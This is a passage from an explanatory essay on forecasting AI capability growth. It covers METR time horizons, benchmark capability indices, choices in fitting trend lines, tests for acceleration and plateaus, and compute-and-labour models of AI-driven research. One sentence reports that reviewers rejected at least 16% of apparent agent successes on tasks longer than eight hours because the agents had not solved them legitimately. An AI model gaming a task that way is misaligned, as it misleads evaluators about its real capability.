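| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

Opus 4.6's horizon is nearly twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's at a 50% success rate, but shorter at 80%. The intervals overlap so much that neither ranking is certain. They are wide mainly because the suite had few long tasks, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Forecasts that use different success rates aren't directly comparable, because each model's 50% horizon in this table is between four and ten times its 80% horizon.

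Many uses need far more than 80% reliability. Extending the curve for Opus 4.6 to 99% gives a horizon of about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The 20-second figure is therefore only an extrapolation, but it shows why a 12-hour horizon doesn't justify leaving an agent unsupervised for a day.

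### What a time horizon does and doesn't mean

A 12-hour horizon describes how hard tasks are for people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean it has a 50% chance on every two-hour task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

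The people METR timed were professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They were skilled but new to the task, so METR thinks they took longer than an expert who already knew the background would in everyday work. Counting only successful attempts may shorten the measured times, since those who would have taken longest are more likely to give up.

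A horizon also applies only to the kind of task METR tested. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of its peers. Software can score every task automatically, none involves working with other agents, and mistakes carry a penalty in only a few. METR has acknowledged these differences from real work. It found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The measure still provides some evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, since some of them write software to a clear specification, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that it provides almost none. But a forecaster can't apply METR's horizons to nursing or management without separate evidence.

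The time horizon has a very wide range. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives figures for leading models that run from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, a ratio of more than 1,400. The scale has no upper limit, and readers have some sense of what a day's work is.

The estimates are less comparable over the years, because they depend on which tasks are in the suite. In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. GPT-5's lead over that model therefore grew from about 16-fold to 59-fold, though neither model had changed. METR attributed most of the differences to the new tasks and random noise. The new estimates mostly stayed within the old confidence intervals, but the estimated speed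 of progress also changed.

Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. METR's formula assumes that multiplying a task's length by ten always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and fitted a flexible curve relating human time to AI difficulty, using results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take people two minutes. Outside that range, the curve is close to METR's straight line.

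A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Fithian's version also predicted results better on data he had held back. He suggests reading horizons alongside charts that show how well human time tracks AI difficulty, especially when the suite changes. His analysis supports Lewis's complaint, but also shows that researchers can measure the unevenness and correct for some of it.

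### METR's November 2026 update

By mid-2026 the best models could do most of METR's tasks, so METR needed longer ones. Timing people on long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

On 20 November METR published results from a new task suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the suite added tasks that are more open-ended than the old ones and tasks that would take people far longer. METR's appendices cover diagnostics for the time horizons and a second modelling method, called MCI.

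Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. They did worse on tasks that call for judgement.

A working week is about 40 hours, more than twice the 17.4 hours for the early Mythos Preview. That ratio is only a rough guide to progress since April, because the two figures come from different suites and most of the human times in the new one are estimates. If experts estimated 40 hours for tasks that would take people 25, the horizon would be too long by the same proportion. METR gave up some accuracy to measure a wider range, which seems reasonable because the old suite could no longer distinguish between the best models.

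### Capability indices

A capability index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, developed the method behind it. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is:

score = σ(a(C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is a slope that is high when the questions are all about equally hard. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The formula resembles METR's, but the difficulties come from the scores, so nobody has to time any people.

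Forecasters can put several benchmarks on one scale when some models have been tested on more than one of them. Suppose there are three models and two benchmarks, Easy and Hard. Both benchmarks have a slope of 1, and Easy has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Score on Easy | Score on Hard | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | – | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| New | – | 73% | 4 |

Old scores 50% on Easy, so its ability is 0. Middle scores 88% on Easy, and σ(2) is 88%, so its ability is 2. Middle scores 27% on Hard, and σ(−1) is 27%, so Hard's difficulty is one unit above Middle's ability, at 3. New scores 73% on Hard, and σ(1) is 73%, so its ability is one unit above Hard's difficulty, at 4.

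Old and New never took the same test, but the index puts them on the same scale. New should score about 98% on Easy, and Old about 5% on Hard. The steps from Old to Middle and from Middle to New are equal on the index, but on Easy alone they would have looked like gains of 38 and 10 percentage points.

New's place on the index depends on Middle's two scores, however. If Middle's developers had trained it heavily for the kind of question in Hard, the index would underestimate both Hard's difficulty and New's ability. New's place also depends on Hard's slope. If that slope were 2 instead of 1, the same scores would put New at 3, and the second step would be half the size of the first. Results from one shared model can't determine both the slope and the difficulty, so the method needs many shared models.

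Ho and colleagues therefore excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The remaining 1,324 scores covered about a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They then found the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted those scores.

The fit doesn't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. For example, adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The public ECI uses the same method with different numbers.

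An index can cover a very wide range, since researchers can add harder benchmarks as the old ones saturate. Its weak point is meaning. To interpret the scores, Ho and colleagues compared them with METR's time horizons and found that a horizon in minutes is roughly:

e^(3.69C − 4.58)

Each additional unit of ability thus corresponds to a horizon about 40 times as long. For GPT-5, the formula gives a horizon of 181 minutes, between METR's original estimate of 138 and its revised estimate of 214. Among models not used to fit the formula, ability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Single benchmarks explained a median of 62%, though one reached 97%, based on about ten models.

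That agreement is encouraging, but the two measures aren't independent. Both use well-specified tasks that are easy to score, and developers build new benchmarks with current models in mind. Lewis argues that an apparent acceleration on both measures in 2024 could therefore come from a flaw they share.

He also compares index scores to IQ, where a statistical convention sets the spacing between scores, so moving from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same gain in intelligence as moving from 85 to 100. The spacing matters most when people use an index to compare rates of progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's version of the ECI to estimate that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). If a unit is easier to gain at the top of the scale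 than lower down, part of that increase comes from the scale rather than from faster progress. The interval accounts for noise in the data but not for this possibility.

A single number also hides differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their index scores predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that required interpreting images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. The choice of benchmarks also affects the index. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count for about twice as much, though the questions would be the same. Ho and colleagues think their collection of benchmarks leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have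 sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check.

High scores don't guarantee useful work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. An index is a good way to track AI's overall progress over many years, but it can't show whether a model is good enough for a particular job.

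### Measures from outside tests

Some forecasters prefer to project a measure of AI's economic impact, such as revenue. Revenue has no ceiling, companies report it in the same units every year, and customers rarely keep paying for something useless. But it also depends on many things besides ability. If a company halves its price and customers buy 50% more, its revenue falls by a quarter. Revenue can also rise for years after a model stops improving, as more firms learn to use it. It is a good measure for an investor, but a clinic can't use it to predict when software will read scans well enough.

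Paid tasks measure usefulness more directly, because a customer with money at stake has decided whether the work was acceptable. But the share of jobs that AI completes can't exceed 100%, and if customers send harder work as AI improves, that share may stay at 60% for years while the AI gets far better. The total number of jobs has no upper limit, but marketing and lower prices can increase it, as well as better AI. METR's expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement, is measured in dollars, so it has no upper limit either. Calculating it requires a good estimate of what human progress costs, which few fields have.

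Forecasters can also sort records of real work by how long each task would take a person. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) does this for the company's own research. Between March and October, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

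The 46% implies a 50% horizon of roughly three hours on OpenAI's own work, less than a tenth of the working-week horizon on METR's new suite. The comparison is rough, because both sets of human times are estimates and the figures may not describe the same model. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds an even larger gap at 80% success. According to Faisal's account of Naam's figures, the horizon on real tasks was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, while estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long.

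Naam is right that people shouldn't read METR's chart as a record of what AI can do in an office. METR gives the same warning, so the error is more in how people use the chart than in the chart. Projecting from company records has its own problem. Staff choose which work to give the agents, and will probably give them vaguer and harder work as the agents improve. A horizon measured from these records would therefore grow more slowly than the agents' ability.

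A firm can avoid much of that drift by keeping a fixed set of its own past jobs, recording how long each took, and running every new model on them. With 50 jobs that took its staff between ten minutes and a week, it could fit a curve as METR does and get a rough time horizon for its own work. It would have to keep the jobs and their answers private, so that no developer trains a model on them, and add longer jobs before models can do all the existing ones.

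## Fitting a trend and extending it

After choosing a measure, forecasters usually project a date by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of past results and extending it. The choices they make in doing this can move the date by more than a year.

### From results to a doubling time

Forecasters have to decide which models to include in a trend. When Epoch AI tested in April 2026 whether progress had sped up, it tried four options. One included only models that beat every earlier model. Another included every main numbered release from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two tracked the best available score day by day, either holding it flat until the next record or drawing a straight line from one record to the next. The straight-line version keeps a cluster of releases from looking like faster progress.

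Fitting a trend to record-setting models suits questions about what the best AI can do. But a model can set a record partly through luck, so a line fitted to noisy records tends to be too high. Fitting the trend to main releases reduces this bias, though it includes models from companies that are still catching up.

The choice of which models to include can determine whether there has been a speed-up at all, as with METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the rate was otherwise unchanged. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.) Including unreleased models makes that argument hard to sustain, and it raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.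 Outsiders can't check all of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

The next step is to take logarithms. Suppose three models come out six months apart, with time horizons of 1, 4 and 8 hours. In base 2, the logarithms are 0, 2 and 3. The best-fitting line through them rises by 3 over the 12 months, or by 1 every four months. A rise of 1 in base 2 is a doubling, so the doubling time is four months. In general, the line is:

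log₂ h = a + t/D

Here h is the horizon, t is the time since the start, a is the line's starting height and D is the doubling time.

In this example, the line gives 9 hours on the last model's release date, but that model's measured result was 8 hours. A forecaster can start the projection from either figure. Starting from the line averages out luck in the last measurement, but starting from the measured result is better if progress has really departed from the line.

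### A worked projection

Suppose we want to forecast when AI agents will reach a 50% horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a horizon of 12 hours. According to Metavert, METR's current doubling time for models since 2023 is 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158.

Going from 12 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/12), or about 3.8 doublings. At 129 days each, they would take about 490 days, until June 2027. The ends of the interval give 395 and 600 days, or March and September 2027.

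That range treats the 12 hours as exact, but METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. Lee reports that METR's David Rein warned on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." With the doubling time held at 129 days, the two ends of that interval give about 640 and 190 days, or November 2027 and August 2026. This range is more than twice as wide as the one from varying the doubling time, so a better measurement of the model would improve the forecast more than a better estimate of that time would.

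The slope matters more in longer projections because an error in it grows with every doubling, unlike an error in the starting value. For a horizon of one working year (2,000 hours), the two ranges are about 400 and 450 days wide.

Combining the two errors would give a range of roughly 175 to 680 days if they were independent, but they aren't quite, because a lucky result for Opus 4.6 both raises the starting value and steepens the line. METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing random samples of its tasks and runs and recalculating the horizons and the trend for each sample. A forecaster can repeat the projection for each sample and report the middle 95% of the dates, so that the range accounts for both errors and the link between them.

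METR's bootstrap doesn't cover errors in the human times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with those errors included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people's times would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the projected date of a working-month horizon by about 155 days.

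The slope is steadier because an error that multiplies every human time by the same amount moves the whole line up or down without tilting it. But an error that affects only long tasks changes the slope. For example, if METR gave its longest tasks to its fastest people, the recent horizons are too short and progress has been faster than the line shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

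Errors on long tasks could also make the measured horizons too long. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the agent had not solved them legitimately. Any such cases the reviewers missed would inflate the newest horizons most. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more in the suite it released in January 2026, and used estimates for the rest.

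The projection can already be compared with newer results. The line from Opus 4.6 reaches about 60 hours in early December 2026. According to Faisal, the leading models reached about 40 hours on METR's November suite. Naam cites a similar estimate of 30 to 40 hours, which Benjamin Todd, the founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, derived from Anthropic's capability index.

A horizon of 40 hours puts AI about eleven weeks behind the line. That is a small miss given how much the line depends on its starting value, since a line from 5.3 hours would have reached only 27 hours by December. The change of suite may also explain part of the gap. Restarting the line from 40 hours in November moves the forecast for a horizon of one working month from June to August 2027, or slightly earlier if the forecaster dates the models by their release. The new result also rules out the earliest dates in the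 original range.

### How the start date changes the slope

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it published doubling times for three start dates. The last column shows the projection from 12 hours using the new suite's doubling times.

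| First models counted | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Horizon reaches a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | February 2028 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | June 2027 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | January 2027 |

Changing only the start date moves the forecast by 13 months. The horizon grows about 17-fold a year if it doubles every 89 days, but less than 4-fold if it doubles every 196 days.

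Early and late start dates both have drawbacks. The full record includes only three record-setting models from before 2023, and they have a large influence on the slope because they are so far from the others. METR also didn't retest them on the new suite, so the new 196-day figure mixes results from two suites. Starting in 2024 avoids these problems but leaves fewer models, so one lucky result can change the slope a lot. A forecaster should justify the start date by something other than the slope it produces, such as a change in how developers train models, and should show the slopes that other dates would give.

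*i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how much can depend on this. In early 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. The author forecast 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40, because recent progress might have been faster. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks. The 131-day doubling time would have given about 41 hours for the end of the year, much closer to METR's November result.

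Trends on other tests give some idea of whether METR's slope is specific to its tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons doubling every two to six months in software, mathematics contests and science questions. Horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at similar rates. At 129 days per doubling, horizons take about two years to grow by that much. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew more slowly, doubling every 20 months.

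*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the same idea to WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. It found a doubling time of 4.8 months (interval 3.8 to 5.8), close to METR's 129 days (about 4.2 months). But it puts Opus 4.6's horizon at about 38 hours, three times METR's figure. Because of this higher starting point, the horizon would reach a working month in December 2026 on WeirdML's line, six months earlier than the June 2027 date on METR's.

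### The shape of the curve

Forecasters who fit a straight line on a logarithmic scale assume exponential growth, but other curves can fit the same results. Suppose the best horizon was 4 hours last year and is 8 hours now. Each curve in the table passes through both points.

| Shape | Next year | The year after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (adds 4 hours a year) | 12 hours | 16 hours |
| S-shaped, with a ceiling of 16 hours | 12 hours | 14.4 hours |
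| Exponential (doubles every year) | 16 hours | 32 hours |
| Faster than exponential (each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last) | about 22 hours | about 115 hours |

The linear and S-shaped curves give the same value for next year, so even a perfect measurement then could not distinguish them. The last curve becomes infinite after three years because each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before (9 months, then 6.75, then about 5), and the total never exceeds 36 months. Such a curve is not believable all the way to its end, but it may describe a period in which progress speeds up further progress.

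More data makes it easier to choose between curves. METR compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves (hyperbolic ones become infinite at a definite date) using AI models released from 2019 to March 2025. The exponential fitted much better than the other two. But a single exponential can fit the whole six years well even if growth sped up in the last two.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

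Epoch AI looked for such a speed-up in four measures: its own capability index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML. It fitted eight curves to each. Three used straight lines: a single line, a line that could bend once, and separate lines for reasoning models (those trained to work through a problem at length before answering) and all other models. The other five steepen over time, some gently and one so sharply that it becomes infinite at a definite date.

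A flexible curve can always be made to fit past data, so Epoch AI judged candidate curves by backtesting. For METR's horizons, it fitted each curve to models released up to January 2024 and measured the error in its predictions for later models. It then added one more model, refitted the curves and repeated this until the data ran out. The main score was the error over the six months after each cut-off. Epoch AI also checked whether dropping any one model, or any tenth of the data, would change which curve predicted best.

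On three of the four measures, a single straight line did worse than a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The pair did best overall on those three, with reasoning models starting higher and improving about two to three times as fast. Several of the steepening curves did nearly as well, so the test is good evidence that progress sped up but can't show whether it is still speeding up. Two straight lines imply that the pace changed once and then held steady, whereas a hyperbolic curve implies that each year will be faster than the last.

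The test also favours the pair of lines in one respect, because Epoch AI added the separate line for reasoning models with hindsight. A forecaster in early 2024 could not have drawn it, since OpenAI released the first reasoning model that September. A backtest excludes later data from the fit, but knowledge of later events can still influence which curves the researcher chooses.

On WeirdML, a single line fitted best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions developers have not been training for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change.

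Part of the acceleration in METR's horizons could come from tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly harder for AI. Even with steady progress, horizons would have risen quickly as models passed through this range in 2023 and 2024. But growth didn't slow after that. Between o3 in April 2025 and Opus 4.6 ten months later, the horizon went from about two hours to twelve, doubling about every 115 days. Epoch AI's capability index and mathematics index also accelerated, and neither depends on how long tasks take humans.

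### Whether growth is levelling off

None of the eight curves in Epoch AI's test was S-shaped, so the test can't show whether progress is about to level off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that METR's data supports a plateau about as well as it supports continued exponential growth.

Their argument starts from how new technologies develop. Each one improves rapidly at first and then levels off. They think the basic language models did this as adding more data and making models larger became too expensive, and that reasoning then took over as the source of growth. In their model, the two multiply:

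horizon = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

The basic model's quality, b, and the quality of its reasoning, r, each follow an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Ge and colleagues prove that, under simplified assumptions, a product of several such curves grows exponentially at first, slows as each curve levels off, and stops growing once the last one has. A long exponential trend may therefore come from a series of breakthroughs, and extending it means assuming that more will arrive in time to sustain it.

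The model, fitted to METR's data, puts the midpoint of b in November 2024 and the midpoint of r in June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. Ge and colleagues also fitted one plain S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models. METR had said that such a fit put the midpoint far in the future, but theirs put it on 6 June 2025, which had already passed. The plain curve missed the measured horizons by about 5 minutes on average, compared with about 18 minutes for METR's exponential.

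METR replies to such arguments that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. For example, suppose the horizons measured in three successive years are 1 hour, 2 hours and 3.9 hours. An S-shaped curve through them has a ceiling of 40 hours. If the third horizon is 3.6 hours instead, the ceiling is 10 hours, and if it is 4 hours, there is no ceiling. METR can't measure horizons anywhere near that precisely.

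The reply works only if growth is still in the early part of the curve, which Ge and colleagues dispute. Whether the data shows a slowdown depends partly on how the fit measures errors. Ge and colleagues measured them in minutes, so missing GPT-5's horizon of 138 minutes by a tenth matters more than missing GPT-4's 5 minutes by a factor of two. The latest few models therefore largely determine their curve. METR measures errors in logarithms, which weights equal percentage errors equally at any length. This is better for a quantity that has grown more than a thousandfold. Ge and colleagues accept that comparing the two errors isn't fair, and that they tested their curves only on the data they had fitted.

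Results from newer models have ruled out the plain S-shaped curve. Such a curve levels off at twice its midpoint value, and the midpoint here was June 2025. The models released just before and after that date, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the ceiling was about 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 had a measured horizon of 289 minutes on the same suite, though its interval was wide enough to include 200. The interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours (about 320 minutes), well above the ceiling.

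The two-part model's projections have also been too low so far. They follow METR's original trend until July and then fall below it. Even starting from Opus 4.5, the original trend would reach only about 20 hours by the end of 2026, but the leading models were at about 40 hours by November. The original trend was therefore too slow, and the steeper slope from 2023 onwards has been more accurate than either. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's update shows some capabilities still improving exponentially.

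Ge and colleagues could answer that a third component has now taken over from reasoning and will also level off. That may be true, but then they can't date the plateau with their model unless they can forecast when breakthroughs will stop, and they agree that the data can't provide that forecast. The simple exponential likewise relies on the unexplained assumption that breakthroughs will continue. For a projection of a year or so, the recent exponential is the better default. The case for allowing for a plateau grows with the length of the projection.

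AI may improve at a different rate on real work than on METR's tasks. Fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's success rates on its own research tasks of two to eight hours suggests that the 50% horizon rose from just under an hour in March 2026 to between two and three hours in October. That is a doubling about every five months, which doesn't look like a plateau. In the same fit, the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 17. These are rough estimates, and the 80% figures are extrapolated to tasks much shorter than those used in the fit. But Naam, who analysed OpenAI's data in more detail, also found that the 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

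On METR's tasks, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. Even so, a projection from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 70 minutes reaches a working month in August 2028, 14 months later than one from its 50% horizon. If the gap between the two horizons is widening on real work, a firm that needs 80% success will wait even longer, and it should fit its trend line to 80% horizons from the start.

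## Adjusting a projection for what drives progress

A trend line is a good guide only while its causes keep growing as they did in the past. Starting in February 2026, the projection from Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of one working month in 490 days. If AI improved twice as fast from the first day, that would take 245 days (until October 2026), and if it improved half as fast, 980 days (until October 2028). The uncertainty in the doubling time gave a range of only about 200 days, so a forecaster who has fitted the line carefully may learn more by asking whether its causes are changing.

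### What goes into progress

Forecasters usually trace AI progress to computing power, better algorithms, data and research labour, including work that AI does itself. More computing power, or compute, lets a developer train larger models and run more experiments. Better algorithms get the same result from less compute, so forecasters often multiply the two and call the product "effective compute". If a company has 2.6 times as much compute as a year ago, and its algorithms need a fifth as much for the same result, its effective compute has grown 13-fold. Thomas Kwa of METR assumes these rates for early 2026 in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). To project a date, a forecaster can assume that multiplying effective compute by a given factor always adds the same number of doublings to the time horizon.

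Labour affects the forecast because more researchers, or faster ones, find algorithmic improvements sooner. AI that writes the code for experiments counts as extra labour, so better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

Data is harder to include. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, assumes in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) that data improves in step with algorithms. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the model, thinks this may be too optimistic. With his settings, the model's median date for fully automated coding was late 2030. He moved his own estimate to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data.

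### If compute grows more slowly

The table shows how long the 490-day milestone would take if compute grew less than 2.6-fold a year. In the middle column, algorithms still improve fivefold a year. In the last column, they slow down in the same proportion as compute.

| Yearly growth in compute | Algorithms unaffected | Algorithms slow equally |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold | 490 days | 490 days |
| 2-fold | 546 days | 676 days |
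| 1.25-fold | 686 days | 2,098 days |
| None | 781 days | Never |

The true delay should lie between the two columns, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. Kwa gives compute between 65% and 88% of the weight in algorithmic research, and labour the rest, so in his model a slowdown in compute soon slows algorithmic progress too.

A slowdown in compute growth would probably not spoil a forecast for next year. In Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, says Google's compute today reflects decisions he made in 2024. Because the lag is so long, forecasters can watch orders for chips and data centres for signs of a slowdown. Kwa assumes compute will grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then slow from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. Forecasts for the 2030s therefore depend much more on the assumed growth in compute.

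Forecasters have also underestimated growth. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, an earlier projection based on the causes of progress, gave 2040 for AGI. AI Futures Project reports that compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected, and that updating the model to reflect this moves its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Progress also depends on how developers divide their compute. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from 2026, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, would by then take up a sizable part of compute spending. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a developer's compute, the developer can increase it 50-fold by moving compute from other uses, but once it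 takes half, it can't grow much faster than the total. Between Opus 4.6 and the leading models on METR's November suite, horizons grew roughly five- to sevenfold a year, depending on how the newest models are dated. This slowdown fits the prediction, but the change of suite could also explain it.

### Counting AI as a researcher

Like a bare trend projection, the AI Futures Model extends METR's time horizons to a guessed horizon at which AI could replace a company's entire coding staff. But it ties the horizon to effective compute instead of calendar time, so the projected date changes when research speeds up or compute growth slows. As AI does more of the coding, the company runs experiments faster and finds better algorithms sooner. Better algorithms raise effective compute, which lets AI do still more of the coding.

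Faster coding helps less and less, because a company that can program a hundred experiments a day may have enough compute to run only ten. The model therefore tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. AI that picks better experiments helps even if the company can still run only ten. Progress can keep speeding up without more compute if AI's taste improves fast enough to offset new ideas becoming harder to find. In some simulations, AI goes from matching the best human researchers to superintelligence within months. In others, progress stalls until the company gets more compute.

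This detail requires 33 parameters, many of which are guesses. Kwa objects most to the one that sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. Changing that parameter alone could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049, and he doubts that anyone can define time horizons well enough to estimate it precisely.

His own model has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. Its main equation gives the speed at which algorithms improve:

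S′ = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

S is the efficiency of the algorithms, L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute matter, and β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find. Dividing L by 1 − f reflects the assumption that people concentrate on the tasks AI can't do. If AI does half the tasks, people have twice as much time for each remaining task.

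A second equation determines f:

f = σ(v(log(CS) − log E))

CS is effective compute, E is the level at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how fast automation rises with effective compute. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve as in METR's time horizons, so f approaches 100% but never reaches it.

Large gains in researchers' productivity produce much smaller gains in the speed of progress. Kwa's ranges imply an α of about 0.1 to 0.35. With AI doing half the tasks, effective labour doubles, but algorithmic progress speeds up by only 7% to 27%. Even with AI doing 99% of the tasks, progress is only 1.6 to 5 times as fast as with no automation. *My picture of the present in AI* similarly estimates that when engineers at leading companies work 1.6 times as fast, AI progress speeds up by a factor of only about 1.15 to 1.2, because engineering is only part of the labour and labour is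 only one of the inputs.

Kwa made several other cautious choices, including leaving out research taste and any built-in tendency for horizons to grow faster than exponentially. Even so, AI does 99% of AI research and development by 2032 in the model's median simulation. That date depends mainly on β and v, for which he had only educated guesses. He doubts that a backtest is possible because AI did so little of the research before 2025. The model's broad agreement with the AI Futures Model is also weaker support than it looks, because he based his model on that one and took some of its assumptions.

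### Reasoning from the difficulty of a task

A more basic objection to trend lines is that people who start from what AI can do now tend to overlook what it will learn to do next. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, gives past examples of this mistake in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025). In 2013, Frey and Osborne expected computers to take over tasks for which programmers could write out the rules. Later in the decade, economists came to see AI as a prediction machine, shortly before it began to write essays and draw pictures. A table of AI's abilities that Andrew Ng published in 2016 did not include programming, mathematics or answering questions.

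Erdil thinks the economist Daron Acemoglu made the same mistake in 2024, when he estimated that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu started with the roughly 20% of tasks that language models could affect, assumed that automating 23% of those would be profitable, and applied a cost saving of about 15%. Erdil calls the estimate reasonable if future AI is just a better language model. But if AI could affect 80% of tasks by the end of the ten years, the same calculation would give about 3%.

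For tasks that AI can't do at all, Erdil would start the projection from the human brain. It performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ by the age of 30. Developers already train models with that much compute, and for most tasks they have as much data as a person sees in a lifetime. He argues that they still lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

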